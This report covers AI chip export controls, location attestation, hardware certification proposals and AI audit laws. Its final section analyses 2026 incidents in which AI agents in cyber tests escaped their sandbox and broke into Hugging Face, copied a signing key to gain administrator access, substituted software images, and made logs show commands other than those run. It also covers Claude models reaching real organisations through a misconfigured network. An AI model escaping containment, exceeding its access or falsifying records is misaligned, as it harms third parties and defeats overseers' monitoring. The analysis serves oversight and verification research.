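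The customer installs an open-source program on each server that sends data about the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. The system works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The evidence is therefore weaker for Hopper chips such as the H100, which smugglers already trade.

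Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first, which made it a poor defence against smuggling, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg).

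On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require some specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips in Commerce Department audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before Congress that week.

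By then the Senate had added the Chip Security Act to its version of the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the final package. His was the last approval needed for its inclusion. Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that the bill had changed little in the negotiations. Location checks were then close to becoming a legal requirement, but Congress still had to pass the defence act.

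### Whether tracking is feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, joined other trade groups in asking for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible.

Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill who has designed chips, gives a different account. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private technical discussions that of course they could do it. According to Infobae, they never put this in writing, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone would not be strong evidence. But independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into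 Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia had a working tool within seven months of the bill's introduction, and within 19 months it claimed the tool covered over 100,000 GPUs. It is therefore no longer credible to call location checks infeasible on recent chips whose owners cooperate.

It is still unknown whether the checks would catch an uncooperative owner. As TecnoAndroid notes, the number of GPUs covered does not show how well the tool resists diversion. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations in an audit or when the requirement will start. It has also not disclosed any penalty for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

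The coverage is less impressive compared with the size of the trade. At $30,000 each, 100,000 GPUs are worth about $3 billion. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one company, Megaspeed International of Singapore, which US and Singaporean authorities are investigating over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The dispute over Megaspeed shows why a signed record would be useful. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the company had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Huang replied that Nvidia had counted every chip, Tom's Hardware reports. Outsiders cannot repeat the count. If each chip had answered regular challenges since delivery, investigators could compare the record of answers with the import records.

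### Back doors and the Clipper chip

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were a bad idea. Transformer suggests that the Chip Security Act had contributed to the regulator's concern.

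The standard precedent for this fear is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Government agencies would have held a copy of each chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could block police access while keeping the encryption. Few customers wanted the chip, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

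The comparison is technically weak. Clipper was designed to give the government access to what people said, whereas a location check has a chip sign a random number, which reveals nothing about the data the chip is processing. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including how heavily customers use their GPUs, but Jacobs notes that it cannot switch off a chip or change what the chip does, and customers can inspect its code.

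Supporters also point to the text of the bill. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. This overstates the clause it quotes, which provides only that nothing in the act shall be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause keeps the Commerce Department from using this act to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop Nvidia from building one or Congress from demanding one in another law.

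Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect. He had already told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Chinese buyers therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote control, even though the present bill would not create such control.

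The Clipper comparison is stronger on commercial grounds. Foreign customers may avoid chips that they believe the US government can watch, whether or not they are right. If they bought from Huawei instead, US checks would cover fewer of the world's chips. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which limits this risk for now. Location checks could also benefit customers, according to O'Gara and colleagues, because owners who can prove that their chips have stayed in place may face less paperwork.

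### Inspections and dummy servers

The committee's text allows "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, objects that the wording does not require inspectors to arrive at random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out or bring missing equipment back. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem by adding unannounced visits to scheduled ones.

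Smugglers have reportedly already prepared for inspections. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a recent case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels from one machine to another. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* also lists non-functional replicas as a way to pass an audit while the real chips go elsewhere. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels would miss these substitutions, even on a surprise visit.

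A signed challenge would expose the replicas, because an empty box has no key to sign with. The inspector could pick serial numbers at random from the import records, then stand beside each of those chips and have it sign a number. If the owner had diverted a tenth of the chips, 30 random picks would include at least one missing chip about 96 per cent of the time. Inspections and technical checks therefore work much better together, although the bill treats them as alternatives.

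Rehman also criticizes the act's timeline. If the act becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements are due by December 2027. The department then has until December 2028 to assess better mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it chooses to. It could move faster. The act also permits but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman would make the record compulsory because a later treaty could use it.

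### From where a chip is to what it does

That record is the most useful part of the trial for checking AI development. Location checks would help verifiers build and maintain the complete list of machines that training audits need. But the list would start with newly exported chips. Unless other rules covered them, it would omit chips already abroad, sold within the United States or made by non-US companies.

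The verifier can also be someone other than the manufacturer. Fleet Intelligence measures the delay to Nvidia's own servers and reports to Nvidia's cloud, so the US government's auditors would depend on a company whose sales they are checking. But if the chip accepts challenges from several parties, a regulator and a foreign government could each place a server nearby and measure the delay with its own clock. They would still have to trust Nvidia's statement that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

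Checking how a chip is used is harder than checking where it is. A location check relies on the speed of light, so false software can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it arrive early. An auditor who wants to know whether a chip was training a model or serving one has no such limit to rely on, and must trust the software that measured the work or repeat some of it. The answer would also reveal more about the owner's business than a location does. If a check that discloses only a rough position could provoke a dispute with China and 19 months of argument in Congress, checks on workloads are likely to meet stronger resistance.

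Yet remote use is already a larger gap in the export controls than smuggling. Chinese companies can rent chips in foreign data centres without moving them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, more than the third that Epoch attributes to smuggling. A chip in Malaysia rented to a company in Beijing would pass every location check. The Commerce Department restricted these rentals in November 2026, and a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it explicit authority to do so, according to The Standard. To enforce such rules, the department needs to know who the customers are, which means checking the cloud companies' contracts and records as well as their chips.

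The original bill took a small step towards checking how chips are used. It would have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification methods" and ways to alter chips that smugglers had acquired. Drafting marks in the July 2025 U.S. House text indicate that lawmakers struck both from the list of methods to study, though the department could still study any other method it thinks appropriate.

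## Who would issue the certificates, and who would accept them?

Even a check of a chip's location needs someone to sign the result. Nvidia designs the chip, times its reply and keeps the record. The US Commerce Department may be willing to rely on that record, but a Chinese ministry probably would not. Certificates have the same limit, because anyone who distrusts the issuer has little reason to believe them. Proposals for AI hardware would give the job of issuing certificates to existing certification authorities, one country's export-control office, a new neutral organisation, or the rival states themselves.

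### Extending the schemes that governments already use

Under Common Criteria, a maker can pay for one evaluation and use the certificate in many countries. Members of the international recognition arrangement agree to accept certificates from the members that issue them. The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is the legal basis for EU-wide schemes such as the EUCC. The European Commission has proposed revising the act.

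The best argument for extending these schemes is that they already have licensed laboratories, experienced evaluators, government reviewers and procedures for withdrawing a certificate. Regulators could start with a protection profile for the part of an AI server that signs attestation reports. After TEE.fail, the profile would have to assume that the attacker owns the machine. Laboratories have tested bank cards against this kind of attacker, since the person holding a card may be trying to extract its key.

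But recognition is weakest for the deep evaluations that an AI audit would need. If a German laboratory examined a GPU's root of trust as thoroughly as a smart card, a Japanese regulator would have to decide for itself whether to trust the findings beyond EAL2, because members outside Europe typically have to accept certificates only up to that level. Members can also decline to recognise a certificate where classified information is involved, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the arrangement. The arrangement could save allied regulators a lot of duplicate work, but it offers little to two rival states.

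The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the Union. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but some of the more sensitive categories need an outside assessment. The act applies to products that companies place on the market, so it may not cover a chip that a cloud company designs for its own data centres.

Two think tanks want public bodies to do more of this work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* would have NIST, the American standards institute, lead an independent review of what is feasible before Congress required any controls on chips. NIST would consult industry and allies, and separate proven methods from the claims of start-ups. CFG's *Strengthening AI trustworthiness* proposes that the EU write specific certification standards into its AI rules and build secure data centres, which would be the first customers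 for chips with governance features. It also concedes that Europe lacks people who can design such chips.

### Making a certificate a condition of export

A government that controls exports can reward certification without asking any other country to recognise the certificate. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposes a "High Security" certificate issued by the US Commerce Department. He starts from a licence exception that let a company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, each year. In countries he considers likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore, he would lower the limit to 200 chips unless the chips were certified. By his figures, each chip costs $25,000, so the 1,500 extra chips allowed with a certificate could add up to $37.5 million a year in sales to each customer.

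To qualify, a chip must resist tampering or show signs of it, and its protections must be costly to remove. It must also meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the exporter and the department can regularly verify that the chip has not moved to a forbidden country. The second is that the chip becomes much less useful for activities such as training dual-use AI models, especially if someone moves it. Makers could apply under the first condition 60 days after the rule's publication and under the second after ten months.

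The department would assess each chip model once, with help from the Defense Department and NIST, and the certificate would cover every identical chip. The maker would have to prove that the chip's protections work, for example by hiring independent evaluators or paying outsiders to find flaws. It would also have to report any evidence that someone had circumvented them, and the department could revoke the certificate. The reporting duty and the power to revoke would make this certificate stronger than one that only describes a product on the day of assessment.

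The plan's main attraction is that companies would then have a commercial reason to develop better protections. The department used a similar incentive in 2016, when it exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the owner encrypted the data to a strict standard. All major US cloud companies now offer services that comply. Burga also sees little danger if the protections fail, because certification would only restore the existing limit. That is true if the limit stays at 1,700 chips, but he leaves open a higher one, and a faulty certificate could then let out more chips than before.

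Under the lower limit, a smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need 50 shell companies instead of six, but this might not slow them much. Burga estimates that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so all 50 might cost well under 1 per cent of the $250 million the chips are worth. The lower limit would help investigators mainly by giving them more companies and transactions to notice.

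The draft would also need rewriting, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule containing this exception. The general idea doesn't depend on that rule. According to Burga, the department had already made another kind of export authorisation conditional on showing that chips stayed in the approved country.

A bigger limitation for AI audits is that a chip could qualify on location and tamper resistance alone, in which case its certificate would contain no information about what anyone trained on it. Burga also advises against using certificates to allow exports to China or Russia, whose governments might defeat the protections. The plan therefore suits the United States and its trading partners but does not reduce the problem of rival states.

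### A neutral body with citizen witnesses

The Trustless Computing Certification Body Initiative, which grew out of a 2018 proposal by Guerreschi and Dhawan, is meant for those rivals. It would create an intergovernmental organisation to set standards and certify equipment, and a first set of products that meet those standards. One product line, Seevik Net, is a secure mobile device about 2 mm thick for diplomats and others with sensitive messages. The other, Seevik Controls, would handle functions around an AI system such as access control, security monitoring and firmware upgrades. The promoters have given priority to the AI controls since March 2023.

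The Trustless Computing Certification Body's standards would require public designs, far more expert review relative to a product's complexity, and oversight of chip manufacture. The proposal has most to offer in overseeing manufacture, because even inspection under a microscope cannot rule out everything a hostile foundry might do. *TCCB Fab* quotes the US Defense Science Board's warning that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication."

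Under the plan, the body would hire an existing European foundry with older and simpler processes to make all the chips in one continuous batch over a few days or weeks. Building a new factory would cost between €200 million for very old technology and €4 billion for the latest, by the promoters' estimate, and somebody would still have to watch what happened inside. At least three trained technicians per shift would check the whole process around the clock, using extra sensors and a copy of the factory's own quality-control data. Five randomly chosen users and four elected by other users would join them as paid, trained witnesses and publish photographs and video of the work. The numbers are not settled, since the plan's summary mentions five witnesses and two technicians.

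Random selection makes the witnesses hard to bribe in advance, and a hostile government would have to fool people it did not choose. Older technology is also adequate for a small control chip, though not for a modern accelerator. But twelve people would be watching a process with some 800 steps. They could see who loaded a wafer into a machine, but they would have to read the dose of a dopant from a sensor. They would depend on the sensors almost as much as on their own eyes, so someone would have to certify the sensors too.

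Most of what is known about the scheme's progress comes from its promoters' own account, last updated in October 2024. They had outlined the body's governance, held a launch in 2021, and built a proof-of-concept mobile device. They reported that nine states and three intergovernmental organisations were interested, and that officials of six states had attended their meetings in Geneva in 2023. They were still looking for founding partners to contribute an average of 2 million Swiss francs each. The account mentions no certified product. *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance*, by Guerreschi's organisation, TCA, describes a four-page application in October 2024 for money to apply the scheme to FlexHEG, with citizen juries as well as witnesses.

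Under the neutrality rule, the body would welcome the United States, China and Israel, but would suspend any application from them until all three had applied. This would prevent any one of them from dominating the early years, but it would also let any one of them keep out the other two by not applying. The body might then spend those years without the United States, whose companies design most of the world's leading AI chips.

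Lawful access is more contentious. The promoters argue that equipment this secure would endanger the public if criminals could buy it, so the certified systems would let authorities obtain data under national or international law. Officials would have to follow a procedure with the same extreme safeguards as the rest of the system and appear in person for every request, which would make mass surveillance harder than it would be with remote access.

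The usual objection to police access is that anyone who deceives, bribes or coerces the people guarding it could use it too. The Clipper chip met this objection in the 1990s. The objection would be stronger for a certifier trusted by rival states, because those states would have to agree whose court orders counted. Rules for AI controls would also need to separate permission to read records from permission to change settings, because an official who could alter an AI system's access controls would have much more power than one who could only read its logs.

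A hostile state or criminal group could also copy the public designs. *TCCB Fab* answers that state intelligence services could stop a foundry from making the copies or secretly insert vulnerabilities into them, and describes such sabotage as easy for Western services. China seems to have little reason to accept a neutral certificate on those terms. If Western agencies can easily sabotage a foundry, the certified foundry needs protection from them too, and the case for the scheme then depends entirely on its witnesses and sensors. The promoters would also consider keeping some hardware designs secret if the other safeguards proved too weak, which would give up part of the openness that outsiders were supposed to rely on.

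### States that check each other

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how states could verify an agreement without a common certifier. It assumes difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of computing can do, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, some of which a treaty has to cover.

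In this scheme, the prover's data centre produces commitments to its code, data and model weights as it works. The prover later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together, and the verifier sends its secret tests there. The neutral centre confirms that the originals match the commitments, runs the tests, and releases only the results.

The commitments could come from confidential computing on existing chips or from new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues suggest running both at once, so that a cheating state would have to break both. They estimate that monitoring hardware outside the chip might take only several months of focused work, whereas a new mechanism inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing. The parties could inspect the external hardware or make it together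 in an older factory. Joint manufacture resembles the factory oversight in Guerreschi's plan, except that each state's own experts would replace the citizen witnesses.

Mutual checks let each state rely on people who answer to it, which neither an American certificate nor a neutral body can offer. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of this kind in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They expect verification to remain limited for AI-enabled weapons even then.

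The neutral data centre is the least plausible part. Cankaya's design avoids any complex machine that both sides must trust by giving each side its own computers in a sealed room. Harack and colleagues' proposal needs a joint facility that can handle state secrets without either side being able to read them, and they list a roadmap for building one as future research. A host government could seize the facility if the agreement collapsed, so the other parties might hesitate to send their most sensitive data there.

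States without the necessary experts would have to rely on an ally. The public would learn only what the governments chose to publish, so the scheme would make states accountable to each other, but citizens and customers would have to trust what governments told them.

More than one of these routes could be used. A domestic regulator with legal powers could use existing certificates and add its own inspections, and an export office could recognise the same certificates to save time. Rival states would still want their own checks for anything that affects their security. For them, mutual verification looks more realistic than a new neutral body, which would first have to earn the trust of states that do not trust each other.

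### What AI laws require now

Certified hardware could help developers prove that they comply with current laws, but for now they can mostly do so with documents. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The developer must also document the amount of computing used for training. The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, but the act does not require attestation. A training transcript would support the reported amount of computing, and an attested server would show that the evaluated model was the one in use.

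In the United States, the most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three groups of developers, with the larger ones also bound by the duties of the smaller:

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
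| Frontier developers | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed verifier that can see unredacted records at any time |

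The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. The summary contains nothing about hardware evidence, so a verifier could ask to see attestation reports, but the developer might not have any. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verifiers. Those requirements would be the obvious place to add technical proof later.

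Such proof would help show whether a model has crossed the threshold. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The count includes operations used for later substantial modifications, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would exceed the threshold if someone then modified it with another 2 × 10^25. An auditor who saw only the second run would not know the total without a provenance record linking the new weights to the old.

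Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight starts too late without independent verification and records made at the time. A developer could give its verifier a cryptographic commitment to its logs each week to show that it had not written them after the fact.

Trahan was rewriting the bill in November 2026, possibly without Obernolte's support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Signed records could show which program had started a training run, but not how carefully a person had considered the run before approving it.

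The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, but she had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This matters for Illinois, whose SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can do such an audit using documents, interviews and access to the company's systems, without a signed report from a chip. California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors, which would help a developer's customers find out who did an audit but would not make the evidence harder to fake.

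The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and external auditors. It is voluntary, so a company could choose whether to offer hardware evidence.

Failing an audit must also have consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, has said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The July bill set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that only just qualified as very large would spend about $9 million a day on AI development, so the fine for a single violation would be large but affordable. Such a company would probably worry more about the bill's emergency orders to suspend a model.

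### Capture by a chipmaker or a government

A body that decides which AI hardware counts as trustworthy would have considerable power over the companies that make it, so those companies would have strong reason to influence the body. They already write many of the protection profiles that laboratories use. CFG points out that evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill for access have a reason to be lenient, and CDT also warns of capture in a September 2026 paper.

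In response, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license verifiers and Congress's audit office report each year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. The June discussion draft behind it, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would have let regulators revoke a verifier's licence if it seriously failed to stay independent or used obsolete methods. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, and the draft would have protected verifiers from claims for losses caused by models they had audited, leaving them with less to lose from a careless audit.

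Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further and ban companies from owning both AI infrastructure and AI systems. She wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The ban would also end arrangements like Google's, in which the company under audit designs the chip that signs the evidence. Jayapal has published only a framework, which does not define an AI company. A less drastic precaution is to require evidence from two unrelated makers, as Apple does for critical parts of its private cloud.

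Two makers are not independent if the same government can pressure both. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. They also cite a New York Times report about the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips. Agents had worked on the case for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and it then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the department placed export restrictions on Megaspeed on 23 November. These events give foreign governments a reason to treat Nvidia's signature and the Commerce Department's as not fully independent, though they don't show that anyone would falsify a certificate.

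A European scheme could create the same problem. CFG compares hardware checks with the International Atomic Energy Agency's neutral inspections, but it also tells the EU that the leading supplier could take a "globally controlling position" in part of the AI chip market. It values that part of the market at €13 billion to €75 billion a year by 2034, assuming governance features account for 1 to 6 per cent of spending on GPUs. Other countries would struggle to see the inspector as neutral if its home industry earned that much from the rules.

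### Costs for small firms

Large companies can also use strict rules to keep out competitors, which the CDT paper calls "regulatory moats". If a Common Criteria evaluation costs $500,000, a maker that sells 100,000 chips pays $5 per chip, while a start-up that sells 1,000 pays $500. Burga would let the department fast-track chips whose security mechanisms it had already approved. A certified open design for the root of trust would help more, because small makers could reuse it without paying for the first evaluation. Someone would still have to check how each maker had built it into its chips.

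The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act exempt small AI developers from audits. Differences between jurisdictions may be a heavier burden. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and may drive some services out of a state. He speaks for companies that want one national rule, but the same cost would arise if every country required its own hardware certificate. Mutual recognition of certificates would reduce that cost, at least among allies.

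### Surveillance and control over other people's computers

A verification system can collect far more than it needs. CSIS recommends that cloud companies verify their customers and monitor high-risk AI work, much as banks look for illicit payments. A regulator would then learn who was using the computing power and perhaps why. Harack and colleagues propose keeping the data inside the neutral centre and releasing only the results, but a hostile verifier could disguise a search for secrets as a compliance test. They therefore suggest "meta-evaluations" to check that a secret test does what its author claims, though they accept that these checks could never be perfect.

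Some certificates would also reward features that let one party limit another's machines. Under Burga's second condition, a chip might need a renewable licence, and its maker or the US government could slow the chip down by refusing to renew the licence. Foreign buyers have reason to worry about this power even if nobody ever uses it. CSIS cites Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because they worried about US control through its software. CSIS recommends voluntary verification instead, with simpler access to American technology for companies that take part.

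A government that insisted on having such a switch could at least adopt the limits that the July FRONTIER Act set for emergency orders. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a hearing and then go to court. Those limits protect an American company with access to American courts, but a hospital in Malaysia whose chips stopped working would need some equivalent, such as a rule that several governments must agree before anyone can withhold a licence.

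## Which AI failures would certified infrastructure prevent or help explain?

Certification costs money and can give a chipmaker or a government new power, so it matters whether certified machines would have prevented or helped explain real failures. AI companies disclosed several serious failures in 2026. Most involved agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out its own steps, such as running commands on a computer.

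These cases involve four kinds of failure, often in combination. In an isolation failure, an agent escapes the environment built to contain it. In a configuration failure, somebody has set up the barrier wrongly, so the agent doesn't have to break through it. In late disclosure, a company knows about an incident but does not promptly tell the people affected. In a failure of model behaviour, the model does something it was not authorised to do.

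### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack computers, agents running the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test area should have had no connection to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a shared service that supplied software packages. They then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

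A certificate on the package service would probably not have prevented this, because in the evaluations Patel described, laboratories look mainly for publicly known flaws. Attestation would not have helped either, since the approved version contained the flaw.

Certified hardware and signed software would have had more effect inside OpenAI's own network. Agents stored their own software image under the name of a trusted one. A machine that checked the image's hash before starting it would have rejected the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. On 13 July, agents copied a secret signing key and used it to give themselves administrator access. Six days later, agents in another test found leftovers of the key and regained that access. If the key had been held in a security chip, an intruder could have used the chip to create signatures but could not have copied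 the key.

According to OpenAI, neither the substituted image nor the later activity on its own network contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. These protections would therefore have limited the damage at OpenAI but done little to protect Hugging Face.

OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Signed reports of the same facts would have gone to the same people. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service. They rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests two days later, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

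OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for risky work, with two independent layers of network controls. A laboratory could certify such barriers, and attestation could show that they were switched on. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September another agent reached a public chatbot from a training run that should have been offline. Detection seems to have improved more than containment. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, agents had been getting online for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test.

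OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Outsiders cannot independently check whether that monitor runs in every test. Attestation could let them check this if the measurements covered the monitor and its settings.

### What the outside investigators had to take on trust

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board in the package service and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

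The investigators worked mainly from material OpenAI gave them, which included about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning, commands and results, and 1.2 million entries copied from the message board. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and could not question the main model involved. They noticed no redactions in the transcripts but had to take OpenAI's word that it had made none. OpenAI also chose the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that the report notes any important removal.

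At first the investigators received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set. METR then drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript behind each one, and estimated that it had transcripts of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

A tamper-evident log would have answered some of the remaining doubts. In such a log, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

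hash n = H(hash n−1, entry n)

If OpenAI had sent the latest hash to an outside party every minute, METR could have confirmed that the records it received in August were the ones the system had written in July. Changing or deleting an entry would have altered every hash after it, so those hashes would no longer have matched the ones already sent. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out. The hashes would also have dated each entry to within about a minute. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them and check its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

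However, a log also preserves any false entries written to it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents made the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found only small and obvious trials of this. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the record METR received, but METR did not set out to verify OpenAI's report.

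The program that writes the log must run where the agent cannot reach it, such as in a protected layer beneath the agent's virtual machine, so that the agent cannot add false entries. Certified low-level systems are well suited to protecting this program. They also protect better against an agent than against their owner, because an agent confined to software cannot open a server and attach a probe, as in the TEE.fail attack.

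Even perfect records have to be interpreted. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find the solutions to the test, but METR concluded from the transcripts that the agents were mostly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

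Shortly before agreeing to this study, METR proposed what a fuller investigation should cover, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Attested records could help establish which models took part and which safeguards were active. METR also proposed asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A training transcript could identify the runs and preserve their checkpoints, but researchers would still have to work out what the model learned from them.

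### A network setting that nobody had checked

The break-in prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs.

The test machines were connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told Claude that the machines had no internet access. It blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Neither company knew about the connection. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

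Attestation is better suited to this failure than to an unknown flaw. A signed report can include a machine's network settings, and a verifier can compare them with the approved ones. But the machine has to measure the relevant setting, which might be in a router or a cloud account instead of the server. Someone also has to know the right value. If an engineer had copied the approved settings from the existing machines, every report would have matched despite the mistake.

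The most useful step might have been for the two companies to agree in writing that the correct setting was "no connection". They could then have easily tested it by having a program on each machine try to reach an outside address. Anthropic listed better checks of internet access and live monitoring among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Attestation would add a record that outsiders could verify, and could repeat the check whenever a machine started.

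Such a record would also have made the search easier. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 12 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. With a log of network settings, reviewers could have gone directly to the connected machines.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

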